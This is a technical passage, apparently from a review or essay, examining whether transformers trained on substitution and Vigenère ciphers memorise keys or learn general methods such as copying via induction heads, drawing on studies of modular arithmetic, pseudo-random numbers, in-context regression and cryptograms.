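English messages need one more check because a test passage may also occur in the training text. Lee and colleagues found near-duplicates of training documents for 4.6% of the validation documents in C4. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) deals with a similar problem by using text written after the training corpus was collected. The cipher experiment could do the same with articles published after 2019, the year of OpenWebText's release. If the control network does equally well on these articles and on held-out OpenWebText, its success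 comes from general statistics of English. If it does worse on the new articles, either it memorised some of the old passages or the language and topics have changed. Removing every test passage that also occurs in the training data and comparing the scores again would help to separate these explanations.

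## Large key spaces built from few parts

A substitution key pairs each of the 26 ciphertext letters with a different plaintext letter. There are 26! possible keys, but all of them are built from the same 26 × 26 = 676 letter pairs, so a key that never appeared in training is new only as a combination of these pairs.

Each pair of a plaintext letter and a ciphertext letter occurs in one key out of 26. Korrapati and colleagues would have used 1.28 million keys in training, so about 49,000 of them would have contained any given pair. A pair appears in a prompt only if its plaintext letter occurs in the message. If the messages were 500 letters long, even a pair with z, the rarest letter in English, as its plaintext letter would have appeared in roughly 18,000 prompts.

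Vigenère keys have the same structure. A 32-letter key has one of 26 shifts at each of 32 positions, so there are 32 × 26 = 832 possible parts. These parts can form 26³² ≈ 2¹⁵⁰ keys, and each part would again have appeared in about 49,000 training keys.

### Learning one pair at a time

With so few parts, a network could in principle learn a separate copying rule for each pair, such as "if the prompt contains O–l and the next letter is O, answer l". With 676 such rules, it could decrypt any letter already in the prompt, under any of the 26! keys, without a general ability to copy.

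An experimenter could check for this by withholding a pair instead of a key. Suppose O never stands for l in training. This removes only one key in 26, leaving about 3.9 × 10²⁶. The test uses keys in which O does stand for l. A network that can copy any letter will answer l once the prompt has shown the pair, but a network with a separate rule for each pair has no rule for this one. Korrapati and colleagues tested new keys but not new pairs.

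The Vigenère cipher also requires some arithmetic. Under the key *cab*, an h at the start of the message becomes J. If N appears later under the same key letter, it must stand for l, because N is four letters after J and l is four letters after h. The answer depends on three letters (J, h and N), so a complete table has 26³ = 17,576 entries. Storing it would take about 83,000 bits, roughly 1% of the lowest estimate of the cipher model's storage capacity. Even with messages of only 100 letters, the average entry would have come up about 5,000 times in training. A network with this table could apply any shift in any of the 2¹⁵⁰ keys, as long as it could identify which earlier pair of plaintext and ciphertext letters to use.

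### How much copying can do

A substitution message can contain at most 26 new letters, however long it is, so copying alone can decode at least 474 letters (95%) of a 500-letter message. Shorter messages contain a larger share of new letters, but copying still decodes about 80 of the first 100 letters of English text, by the same calculation as for the lookup decoder. These figures depend on the size of the alphabet and the frequencies of the letters, not on the number of keys.

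Copying is useful in ordinary text too, because names and phrases recur. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that a model could predict 31.7% of the tokens in a large training corpus by finding an earlier occurrence of the preceding token and copying the token that followed it.

### How a transformer copies

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At each position in the prompt, a head scores every position so far and brings in information, mostly from the positions with the highest scores. The head's weights determine how it scores positions and what information it moves.

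Two heads in different layers can together copy from an earlier match. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces the process on the sequence "a b c a b", which the network continues with c. In the cipher prompt K h D e O l O, the same process would work like this:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each letter to the one before it. At the position of l, it adds a record that the preceding letter was O.
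2. In a later layer, a second head, called an induction head, starts from the final O. It gives its highest score to the position with the record "preceded by O", which is the position of l.
3. The induction head copies l from that position to the output and so raises the probability of l.

Nothing in these steps depends on what a letter means, so the same weights work for every key.

Ciphertext and plaintext share a single alphabet in the cipher prompts, which complicates the matching. Suppose the message after *hello* continues with another l, so that the next ciphertext letter is again O. The prompt now ends with F o O, where the last two letters are the same token to the network. A head that matched letters anywhere in the prompt could match the plaintext o and copy the letter after it, which is the ciphertext O. To avoid this mistake, the head must match only ciphertext letters, which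 always occupy the odd-numbered positions. GPT-2 networks can learn to do this because their input includes each token's position.

The two kinds of head tend to develop together. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a small transformer had neither at training step 120. By step 200, as its loss fell sharply, first-layer heads attended to the previous token and second-layer heads attended to the token after an earlier match. Removing induction heads from small attention-only networks weakens their in-context learning, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but the mechanism becomes more complicated in larger networks.

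Korrapati and colleagues did not examine their model's attention heads. Its 12 layers plausibly include an induction circuit, but this is an inference from the model's accuracy and from other researchers' findings in similar networks.

### Copying from 32 places back

For the Vigenère cipher, the model has to do more than match letters. It has to find an earlier pair at the same position in the key, work out the shift and apply it to the new letter. With a 32-letter key, one such pair is always 32 places back.

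If the model trained only on 32-letter keys always reuses the shift from 32 places back, that would explain why it needed 32 pairs under a 16-letter key and failed under a 20-letter key. This is only an inference, but it leads to definite predictions for other key lengths. The reused shift is right whenever the key length divides 32 exactly. Otherwise, it is right only when the key letters at the two positions happen to match, which is one time in 26.

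| Key length | Predicted accuracy after 32 pairs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 8 | 100% | not tested |
| 16 | 100% | high, but only after 32 pairs |
| 20 | about 4% | near chance |
| 31 | about 4% | not tested |
| 32 | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | about 4% | not tested |

Two results at unfamiliar lengths are weak evidence, because a model that stored 32 shifts and applied them in order would produce the same pattern. A test at length 31 would be informative, because a model that can find the key length even roughly should handle a key one letter shorter than usual.

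The accuracy at each position under 20-letter keys would also help. Korrapati and colleagues describe it as near chance throughout, but this cannot be true of the first 20 letters if the messages were in English. Those letters use 20 independent random shifts, as they would with a 32-letter key, so the model's accuracy on them must be the same as in the original test, where it was far better than the simple decoders. If the model reuses shifts from 32 places back, it should keep guessing from the patterns of English up to the 32nd letter. Its accuracy should then drop suddenly to about 4%, well below the 12.5% it could get by always answering "e". If the model had simply failed to find the key, there would be no reason for its accuracy to drop at that point.

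Altering a single pair would be an even more direct test. Under a 16-letter key, the 8th, 24th and 40th letters have the same shift. An experimenter could change the 8th pair to show a different shift and leave the 24th as it was. If the model reuses the shift from 32 places back, it will get the 40th letter wrong in a predictable way.

There are 2⁶² times as many 32-letter Vigenère keys as substitution keys, but the Vigenère model had the narrower skill. It failed when the key became 12 letters shorter, while the substitution model worked on new keys from the whole family of substitution ciphers. The comparison is not entirely fair, since a substitution key has no length to change, but the number of keys did not predict the failure.

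### When the distance varies

Korrapati and colleagues trained another model on a mixture of keys 4 to 32 letters long. Although the mixture contains only 4% more keys than the 32-letter keys alone, accuracy levelled off at about 70% on the mixture, compared with 100% on the 32-letter keys. The simple search program could decrypt the mixture perfectly.

Always reusing the shift from one fixed distance would not be enough to reach 70%. A distance works for every key length that divides it, but within the longest prompts of 1,535 pairs, no distance works for more than 14 of the 29 lengths. One of the best, 840, would give the right answer about half the time. The model must therefore have adapted to the key length to some extent, or switched to predicting from English when its usual distance failed. Korrapati and colleagues report only the average over all lengths, so the model may have decrypted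 text perfectly at some key lengths and hardly at all at others.

Transformers can learn to choose the right distance in a simpler task. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, generated sequences in which each symbol depended on the one a certain number of places back. This distance stayed the same within a sequence but varied between sequences, for example among 1, 2 and 3, so the model had to work it out from the sequence itself. Three-layer transformers came close to the best possible predictions, while two-layer ones failed.

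D'Angelo and colleagues built a three-layer network by hand. The first layer scores how well each possible distance explains each symbol, the second adds up these scores over the whole sequence, and the third copies from the distance with the highest total. They found similar attention patterns in trained networks. In their experiments, performance improved with more heads in the second layer until there was one for each distance.

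The cipher model has plenty of layers, so lack of depth is unlikely to explain its 70%. But it has only eight heads per layer and has to distinguish 29 key lengths. Korrapati and colleagues suggest a larger network, longer training, or starting with keys of one length and gradually introducing others.

### Questions that copying cannot answer

To find out whether a model has learned to do more than copy, an experimenter needs prompts that determine an answer without containing it. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) made such prompts from finite groups in *In-Context Algebra*. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into an element of the set, subject to a few rules. For example, the hours on a clock form a group under addition. On a clock with only three hours, 0, 1 and 2, adding 1 and 2 gives 0.

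The prompts replace the elements with letters and list facts about them. If q stands for 1, r for 2 and p for 0, two facts are "qq=r" and "qp=q". The model might then have to complete "qr=". The answer is p, because combining q with different elements always gives different results, and r and q are already taken. The same kind of elimination rules out used letters in a substitution cipher.

Todd and colleagues assigned the letters at random for every sequence, so a model could not memorise what each one meant. There are about 29 billion ways to assign 16 letters to the elements of one ten-element group. But as with the ciphers, the many combinations came from few parts, since training used only 11 groups with three to ten elements each.

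Although the letters were random, facts often recurred within a sequence, so copying was still useful. After 50 facts, the model could answer 45% of the questions by copying, and after 200 facts about 90%. Todd and colleagues therefore also tested the model on questions whose answers it could not copy from the prompt. If the question was "qr=", for example, neither "qr=" nor "rq=" had appeared earlier. The model's accuracy on these questions stayed low early in training, then rose abruptly, and the trained model answered them almost perfectly.

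The model also did well on three eight-element groups that were not in its training data, even when it could not copy. Among systems that obey fewer rules than a group, its accuracy was high on semigroups, no better than 50% on quasigroups, and close to zero on magmas. The failure on magmas is not surprising, because their results can follow any pattern, so the known results need not give any information about the missing one.

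To see what an average score didn't show, Todd and colleagues wrote programs for five ways of answering. They tried the programs in order on each question and recorded the first one that worked. They also gave the model questions designed to test each method separately.

| Simplest method that works | Share of ordinary questions | Share when copying is impossible | Model's accuracy on targeted questions |
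|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the same fact | 67.9% | – | 100% |
| Copy the fact with its two letters swapped | 12.1% | – | 98% |
| Recognise the identity, an element that changes nothing | 4.2% | 28.7% | 99% |
| Eliminate results already taken | 2.7% | 39.1% | 97% |
| Chain several facts together | 3.6% | 16.9% | 60% |

Copying is enough to answer 80% of ordinary questions. Fewer than 4% require chaining facts, so the model's weakness at chaining hardly affects its ordinary score. The shares are averages over prompts of different lengths, while the accuracy is for prompts with 50 facts.

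A network that could do little besides copying might still get a high average score. Todd and colleagues reduced their network's width to 256, the same as the cipher model's. It still copied perfectly but answered only 61% of questions correctly when copying was impossible. After 200 facts, when 90% of ordinary questions allow copying, it would have scored about 96% overall.

### The head that copies

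A model may be able to reach the same correct answer by several methods, so Todd and colleagues intervened in the model's calculations to find out which one it used. They ran the model on a prompt where copying was possible and saved the output of one attention head. They then inserted this output into a run on another prompt, where copying was impossible, and measured how much the probability of the first prompt's answer increased.

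For one head in layer 3, the average increase was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. No other head produced an increase above 0.08. The same head was the main one for copying swapped facts, with an increase of 0.48.

This head copied whether or not the answer was right. When Todd and colleagues added a repeated fact with a false answer, the head raised the probabilities of both the true and false answers. In some groups, changing the order of two elements changes the result, so copying the answer from a swapped fact is often a mistake. On questions from these groups, the head's top choice was the letter it attended to most 97% of the time, but was correct only 32.5% of the time. The copying head also helped recognise the identity. When a question contained the identity, another head raised the probabilities of both letters in the question, and the copying head lowered that of the identity, leaving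 the other letter as the answer. Several heads contributed to elimination.

The model learned these skills in much the same order in every training run. It learned to copy abruptly, then gradually improved at elimination and at recognising the identity, and learned to chain facts last.

### Predicting pseudo-random numbers

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, found a similar progression from copying to learning a rule. They trained transformers on sequences from linear congruential generators, which produce each number from the one before it:

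$$x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m$$

Here "mod *m*" means the remainder after division by *m*, which the paper calls the modulus. With *a* = 5, *c* = 3, *m* = 16 and a starting value of 0, the sequence begins 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5. It goes through all 16 numbers before repeating. Other choices of *a* and *c* give much shorter cycles.

In one set of experiments, Tao and colleagues kept the modulus the same and tested the models on values of *a* and *c* excluded from training. In another, the test modulus was also new. Both are stricter tests than using a new cipher key, because the individual values were new, not just their combination. The models succeeded in both, with test moduli of up to 2¹⁶ in the second.

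If a sequence repeats within the prompt, a model can predict it by copying. The training data contained both these short cycles and longer ones, while the test used only sequences that went through all *m* numbers. The models learned to predict the short cycles early and the long ones later. When the modulus varied, accuracy on new moduli rose as the models learned the long cycles.

Tao and colleagues then trained one model only on short cycles and another only on long ones. Only the second generalised to the test sequences. Both training sets contained many different generators, so variety alone did not make a model learn the rule. The first model could do well in training just by copying.

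For a fixed modulus, the models also learned to look back a certain distance, but their method is more sophisticated than copying whole numbers. In the example above, numbers eight places apart have the same last three binary digits, because they leave the same remainder when divided by 8. The second number is 3 and the tenth is 11. From the second number alone, a model can infer that the tenth must be 3 or 11, the only numbers below 16 that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 8.

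For a modulus that is a power of two, the last *k* binary digits repeat every 2ᵏ places. A longer prompt therefore lets a model look further back and copy more digits. Tao and colleagues found that accuracy jumped at the 2nd, 4th and 8th places, and at later places that were powers of two. In a one-layer model trained with modulus 2,048, the attention head gave its greatest weight to the position 2ᵏ places back, for the largest *k* that fitted in the prompt. When the researchers blocked everything except that position, the model still copied the last digits correctly but could no longer predict the others, which it had been calculating from several earlier numbers.

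Tao and colleagues saw the expected distances in the attention weights, then changed the calculation to check what those weights did. This is much stronger evidence than anyone has that the Vigenère model reuses shifts from 32 places back. The method Tao and colleagues describe works for every *a* and *c* with the same modulus, but the useful distances depend on the modulus. Looking back a fixed distance can therefore be part of a correct general method for one family of tasks and still fail outside it.

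When the modulus varied, the models had to estimate it from the prompt, much as the mixed-length Vigenère model must find the key length. One head attended to the largest numbers so far, which give a rough estimate because every number is smaller than the modulus. Tao and colleagues replaced this head's output with its output for a sequence with modulus 1,024. The model then often predicted numbers below 1,024, although the actual modulus was 2,048. Replacing the output of any other head did not have this effect.

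In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) repeated the exercise with generators that scramble each number before revealing it. A modulus of 2¹⁶ allows more than 500 million valid pairs of *a* and *c*. A model trained on 1,024 values of each, or about a million pairs, succeeded on values it had never seen. Accuracy again improved in steps at powers of two.

### Sorting test questions by the simplest method

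A high average score can come mostly from copying, so evaluators should group test questions by the simplest method that can answer them and score each group separately. Doing so can change which of two models looks better.

Şahin and colleagues showed this with two language models with a billion parameters each. They trained one in the usual way. For the other, they left out of the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying, so training did little to reward copying. They tested both on 34 tasks, such as naming a country's capital after five examples. On all the questions, the ordinary model scored 20.6% and the other 19.5%. When they excluded questions whose answer was also the answer to one of the examples, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the other rose to 22.1%.

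They found the same problem with a common measure of in-context learning, which compares a model's loss on the 500th and 50th tokens. In the ordinary model, this measure improved suddenly during training. It did not improve suddenly on tokens that copying could not predict, so the jump had mostly come from learning to copy.

For the ciphers, the groups would be as follows.

| Cipher | Letter to decrypt | Simplest method |
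|---|---|---|
| Substitution | its pair is already in the prompt | copy its partner |
| Substitution | new, with one plaintext letter left | eliminate the others |
| Substitution | new, with several plaintext letters left | guess among them, using English |
| Vigenère, known length | its shift has not yet appeared | guess from English |
| Vigenère, known length | the same letter has appeared at the same key position | copy its partner |
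| Vigenère, known length | a different letter has appeared at the same key position | work out the shift and apply it |
| Vigenère, unknown length | its shift has appeared | find the key length, then copy or apply the shift |

A good score in one group shows that the model has the listed method or another that works at least as well. The score does not show which method the model has, so interventions like those of Todd and colleagues are still useful.

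Sorting the letters also shows that the 32-letter Vigenère model learned more than its failure on 20-letter keys might suggest. On the second pass through the key, only about one English letter in 15 matches the letter 32 places earlier, so copying letters would give about 7% accuracy, or perhaps 20% with guesses from English letter frequencies. The model reached 100%, so it must have learned to apply a shift to a different letter, which the substitution model never had to do.

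## Training on a limited number of tasks

Korrapati and colleagues drew a new key for every prompt, so a stored key could never have lowered their model's loss later in training. A more direct test of memorisation reuses a limited set of tasks throughout training, with new examples each time, so that storing a task can lower the loss. The researcher then compares the model's performance on those tasks with its performance on new tasks. A model that depends on stored tasks will do well only on the tasks it was trained on. Repeating the experiment with larger sets shows how many training tasks are needed before the model also succeeds on new ones.

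### Regression with a fixed set of vectors

Raventós and colleagues ran this test on a version of Garg and colleagues' regression problem. Each task is again a random vector *w*, but with eight numbers instead of 20. A prompt has up to 16 examples, and each output is *w*·*x* plus random noise of variance 0.25. The model predicts every output from the examples before it.

Before training, the program drew *M* vectors. Each training prompt used one of them, with new inputs and new noise. The main model had eight layers and trained on 128 million prompts regardless of *M*, which went up to 2²⁰ (about a million). Each vector therefore appeared in two million prompts when *M* was 64, and in about 3,900 when *M* was 2¹⁵.

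Because of the noise, a stored vector that fits badly becomes less likely but is not ruled out. The memorising predictor therefore always gives an answer, unlike in the cipher.

### The two predictors as formulas

When the error is the squared difference, the best prediction is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. Let *p*(*w*) be the assumed distribution of tasks. After some examples $(x_j, y_j)$, the best estimate of the vector is

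$$\hat w=\frac{\int w\,p(w)\prod_j p(y_j\mid x_j,w)\,dw}{\int p(w)\prod_j p(y_j\mid x_j,w)\,dw}$$

and the prediction for a new input *x* is $\hat w\cdot x$. The two predictors differ only in *p*(*w*).

The memorising predictor gives each of the *M* training vectors a probability of 1/*M*. The integrals become sums, and since the noise is normal with variance σ², the estimate is

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}},\qquad E_i=\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2.$$

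This is an average of the stored vectors in which those that fit the examples best count most.

The generalising predictor uses the normal distribution from which the vectors came. The product inside the integral is then proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big(\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2\big)\Big),$$

where *X* has one row for each input and *y* lists the outputs. As a function of *w* this is another normal curve, so its average is at its peak. Setting the gradient to zero gives

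$$\hat w_{\text{gen}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. Statisticians call this ridge regression. It is least squares with a pull towards zero, which matters less as examples accumulate.

An example with one number instead of eight shows how the two predictors behave. Suppose a model has stored the values −1.5, 0.5 and 2. For simplicity, every input is 1 and the outputs contain no noise, though both predictors still allow for it.

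| Examples | True value 0.5 (stored): memorising | True value 0.5 (stored): generalising | True value 1.2 (fresh): memorising | True value 1.2 (fresh): generalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 1.17 |

On the stored value, the memorising predictor is better throughout. On the fresh value, it does well after one example, but only because its mix of 0.5 and 2 happens to fall close to 1.2. With ten examples it settles on 0.5, the nearest stored value, and is far off. The generalising predictor gets closer with every example.

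### From memorising to generalising

With up to about 2⁶ = 64 training vectors, the predictions of Raventós and colleagues' transformer closely matched those of the memorising predictor. The transformer was about as accurate as possible on the training vectors but much less accurate than ridge regression on new ones. With more training vectors, its predictions moved away from the memorising predictor's and towards ridge regression's, and it became much more accurate than the memorising predictor on new vectors.

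To find where one behaviour replaces the other, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of vectors, *M*, fixed and trained on two or four times as many prompts. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ vectors (roughly 16,000 to 33,000), the extra training made the network more specialised. Above the threshold, it unexpectedly brought the predictions closer to ridge regression, even on vectors that were not in the set. The threshold was the same with longer training and larger batches.

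A model that scores well on new vectors might only be partway to memorising its training set, in which case more training would make it worse on new vectors. Raventós and colleagues tested for this in a smaller, four-layer model, whose threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² training vectors. Below the threshold, the model approached ridge regression early in training and later moved away. For most set sizes below the threshold, the time before this turning point grew roughly in proportion to *M* to the power 0.47, where *M* is the number of training vectors. Above the threshold there was no turning point, even after two million steps, four times the usual length. One could still appear in a longer run, and Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that their training was finite.

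They also tested vectors halfway between two training vectors, rescaled to a typical length. With 2⁵ training vectors, the transformer did no better on these than the memorising predictor. With 2¹⁰, it did better than the memorising predictor but worse than ridge regression, and with 2¹⁵ it matched ridge regression.

The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴ vectors in 8 dimensions, 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32, so it about doubled each time the dimension doubled. By contrast, the number of stored vectors needed to cover the space closely enough to give good answers grows exponentially with the dimension. With 2²⁰ vectors, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, while the memorising predictor moved further from it as the dimension rose.

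The threshold also depends on the network and its training. Stronger weight decay lowered it, though the predictions became less accurate. Adding layers to the small model raised it. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, attribute the threshold to the statistics of the training tasks. Cagnetta (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, attributes it to the amount of data, and *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* attributes it to the speed and capacity of memorisation.

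### Why beating the memorising predictor matters

With enough stored vectors, some will be close to any new one, and the memorising predictor approaches ridge regression as *M* grows. A model that has memorised a large training set can therefore score well on fresh vectors.

The memorising predictor gives the best possible answers under the assumption that the task is on the list, so a model that clearly beats it on fresh tasks cannot be relying on that assumption. This comparison goes further than Garg and colleagues' simulation, which considered only the single nearest vector, and their run with 10,000 vectors, which tested only one size of training set.

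The memorising predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training vectors, so a network that fully minimised its training loss would behave like it. Above the threshold, the transformer did well on new vectors, while its training loss stayed higher than the memorising predictor's. When every prompt has a new task, by contrast, the generalising predictor has the lowest training loss. A network that succeeds on new tasks is then doing what it was optimised to do, so its success is weaker evidence about whether it tends to memorise.

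The runs with few vectors also matter because they show that the test can detect memorisation. On the same test, the same network appeared to memorise with 64 vectors but not with 2¹⁵. If it had generalised at every value of *M*, the test might have been unable to reveal stored vectors.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network did well on new tasks because it had stored its vectors imprecisely. Imprecise vectors could do better on new tasks because they cover the gaps between the exact ones. The researchers built a smoothed memorising predictor, which replaces each stored vector with a small cloud of possible vectors around it, and chose the cloud width that gave the best results on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more vectors, the transformer still beat this predictor.

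Lack of space is not an obvious explanation either. The transformer's layers have about 1.6 million weights, and 2¹⁵ vectors contain about 262,000 numbers. At Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, the weights could store about 21 bits for each number, which is ample. At Song and Ye's estimate, they could store fewer than five, enough for only a rough approximation of each number.

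### Scrambled images

Kirsch and colleagues had earlier found a similar change with images. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To make a task, they multiplied the pixels of every image by the same random matrix, which scrambles the picture, and shuffled the ten labels. The model saw a sequence of scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next one. Each new matrix and shuffle makes a new task, so they could make as many tasks as they wanted, and they chose how many to include in the training set.

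Combining their two criteria, improvement with examples and success on new tasks, gives four possible results.

| | Succeeds only on training tasks | Also succeeds on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **No improvement with examples** | task memorisation | zero-shot generalisation |
| **Improves with examples** | task identification | general-purpose learning |

As the number of training tasks grew, the transformers went through three of these four. With few tasks, they labelled the first image as well as the last, because they could apply a stored solution immediately. With more tasks, they needed several examples to identify the task, and they improved with examples only on training tasks. With at least 2¹³ = 8,192 tasks, they also improved on new ones, including scrambled pictures of clothing, although the training images were all digits.

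For comparison, Kirsch and colleagues trained simpler networks that saw one image at a time, with no examples. The number of tasks these networks could fit rose in proportion to their size, and they never succeeded on new tasks. One would expect both results from storage alone. A large enough transformer trained on enough tasks had no such limit.

To study the change from identifying tasks to learning them, the researchers trained a small transformer 32 times, with different random seeds, on each of several numbers of training tasks. The final training losses fell into two clusters. In the memorising cluster, the loss rose with the number of tasks, as the network ran short of capacity. At around 6,000 tasks, some runs reached a lower loss by learning a method that also worked on new tasks. With many more tasks, every run learned such a method.

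With about 6,000 training tasks, two runs with the same kind of data and the same network could learn different methods. Inferring the method from the number of tasks alone would give the same answer for both runs, which would be wrong for one of them.

Here the generalising runs had the lower training loss, whereas in regression the memorising predictor did. These results are compatible because the memorising predictor is idealised and has unlimited memory. A small network that cannot store 6,000 tasks well may do better with a general method, even on the tasks it has seen.

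Kirsch and colleagues also used prompts that repeated ten random images with random labels. As in the substitution cipher, the model only has to find an earlier match and copy its label. A transformer trained on scrambled digits was 100% accurate after 99 examples. It reached 74% on new scrambles of digits, where it has to recognise images that are similar but not identical.

### Modular arithmetic with some tasks held out

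The tasks so far came from unlimited supplies. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, ran the test in a space so small that they could list every task. Each task is a rule

$$z=ax+by \bmod 29,$$

where *a* and *b* are whole numbers from 0 to 28. There are only 29² = 841 such rules. The prompt gives up to 32 examples of *x*, *y* and *z* but never reveals *a* and *b*. If *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, for instance, the inputs 4 and 2 give 22, and the inputs 10 and 7 give 65, which leaves a remainder of 7.

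Before training, He and colleagues set aside some rules for testing, so none of the test rules were in the training set. If they had trained on 256 rules and picked test rules at random from all 841, about 30% of the test rules would have been in the training set.

They also set aside some pairs of inputs, which gives four kinds of result.

| Phase | New inputs, training rules | Training inputs, new rules | New inputs, new rules |
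|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorisation | fails | fails | fails |
| In-distribution generalisation | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Out-of-distribution memorisation | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

All four appeared in a six-layer transformer, depending on the number of rules and the share of input pairs in training. In the third, the model can apply a new rule, but only to inputs that were in its training data, so it clearly passes a test on new tasks while relying on something else it has memorised. A cipher model that behaved this way would succeed with new keys but fail on a letter pair withheld from training.

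The six-layer model could solve new rules when it was trained on about 256 or more. As its accuracy on new rules improved, its accuracy on the training rules fell. He et al. take this as a sign that the model had switched from choosing among stored rules to working out the rule from the examples.

With 256 rules, the six-layer model's accuracy on new rules rose during training and then fell, and by the end the model had largely lost the ability to generalise. It kept this ability with 512 rules. A four-layer model trained on 256 rules still generalised at the end. A researcher who tested the six-layer model only once could have concluded that it generalised or that it memorised, depending on when they tested it.

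Success on new rules could also come from more than one method. The simpler one, which He and colleagues call ratio matching, scales an earlier example. If 4 and 2 give 22, then doubling the inputs to 8 and 4 doubles the answer to 44, which leaves 15 after division by 29. This works only if the new inputs are a multiple of an earlier pair. The more general method, modular regression, combines examples. If 10 and 7 give 7, adding this example to the first gives inputs of 14 and 9 and an answer of 22 + 7 = 29, which leaves 0. Any two examples whose inputs are not multiples of each other are enough to solve every other case.

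Apart from the pair 0 and 0, the possible inputs fall into 30 groups whose members are multiples of one another. With random inputs, ratio matching therefore works for about 65% of questions after 31 examples. The two-layer model mostly stayed with this method. The four-layer model used it with few examples and switched to modular regression at about ten. He et al. compared its answers with what each method would give and found matching patterns inside the network.

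Two features of the design limit the conclusion. A new rule could reuse values of *a* and *b* that had each appeared in training, but not together, much as a new cipher key reuses letter pairs. He et al. also chose the training rules in structured groups of four and included every rule equally often in each batch. When they sampled at random instead, the models could not learn any of the rules.

### Substitution ciphers without example pairs

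The experiment closest to Korrapati and colleagues' is in *ALICE* (Shen and Smith, 2025), which uses the same cipher. Shen and Smith trained a transformer with 85 million parameters to solve cryptograms, the puzzles found in newspapers. The model receives only the ciphertext, with spaces and punctuation intact, and has to produce the whole plaintext. It gets no matching pairs of letters, so it cannot copy and must work out the key from what it has learned about English.

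The model trained on unlimited random ciphers had an average error rate on new ciphers of 1.09% of characters for texts shorter than 128 characters and 0.06% for longer ones. In a separate experiment, Shen and Smith made ten pools of between 10 and 10,000 ciphers, trained a new model on each pool for 50,000 steps, and tested every model on ciphers drawn from all 26! possibilities.

The model trained on 1,500 ciphers had "near perfect accuracy" on new ones, but the model trained on 1,000 did not. All the models reached a low training loss, and those that failed on new ciphers reached it much faster. The models trained on 750 and 1,000 ciphers did well on new ciphers early in training, then got much worse and only partly recovered. This resembles the temporary success that He and colleagues observed near their own threshold.

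Shen and Smith make nearly the same argument as Korrapati and colleagues. They say that 26! possible ciphers make memorisation infeasible, so strong performance on unseen ciphers indicates true generalisation. The conclusion is right, but their own experiment shows that the reason is wrong, because the models trained on small pools apparently did memorise, although the number of possible ciphers was the same. A pool of 1,500 ciphers takes up only about 130,000 bits, and even by the lowest estimate, this network can store 67 million, so it could have memorised the pool. Its accuracy on ciphers outside the pool is the evidence that it learned something more.

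They also stress that 1,500 ciphers are only 3.7 × 10⁻²⁴ of all possible ciphers. That fraction makes the result look more surprising than it is, because a random pool of 1,500 ciphers contains each of the 676 letter pairs about 58 times. However, covering the pairs was not enough. The models trained on 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 ciphers all failed to generalise reliably, even though a pool of 250 would almost certainly include all 676 pairs.

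The same fraction is the chance that a random test cipher was in the pool of 1,500. Shen and Smith give 2.5 × 10⁻²⁷, which is the chance of matching one particular cipher, but both figures are negligible.

They did not compare their models with a memorising predictor or report accuracy on the training ciphers separately. A model that solves new ciphers could still have a stored list of the training ciphers that helps it solve those. Tests on short texts would reveal such a list, because it takes about 11 bits of information to identify one cipher out of 1,500 and 88 to identify one out of 26!. A model with the list could therefore decrypt much shorter texts under training ciphers than under new ones.

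### The size of the space and the number of tasks

The four experiments define success differently and use different networks, so their thresholds are not directly comparable. They do show that the threshold depends little on the number of possible tasks.

| Study | Possible tasks | Training tasks needed for success on new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, regression in eight dimensions | unlimited | 16,000 to 33,000 |
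| Kirsch and colleagues, scrambled images | unlimited | about 8,000 |
| He and colleagues, modular arithmetic | 841 | about 256 |
| Shen and Smith, cryptograms | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 to 1,500 |

The cryptogram model needed about five times as many training tasks as the arithmetic model, though its space of possible tasks was about 5 × 10²³ times as large. In all four studies, some models trained on too few tasks failed on new ones, and in three of the studies the space of possible tasks was enormous or unlimited.

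### The same test for the cipher model

Korrapati and colleagues varied the batch size and prompt length but did not report a run with a fixed set of keys. For such a run, the program would draw and save *M* keys before training. Each prompt would use one of these keys with a new message, and everything else would stay the same. If messages were repeated, the model could memorise them as well as the keys, and the experimenter could not separate the two effects.

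The table shows what different values of *M* would mean for a training run of 1.28 million prompts. The last column gives the number of different letters after which, on average, fewer than 0.1 of the wrong keys on the list would still fit.

| Training keys | Prompts per key | Bits to store the keys | Letters needed to identify the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 128,000 | 880 | 2 |
| 100 | 12,800 | 8,800 | 3 |
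| 1,000 | 1,280 | 88,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 128 | 880,000 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 13 | 8.8 million | 5 |
| 1,280,000 | 1 | 113 million | 6 |

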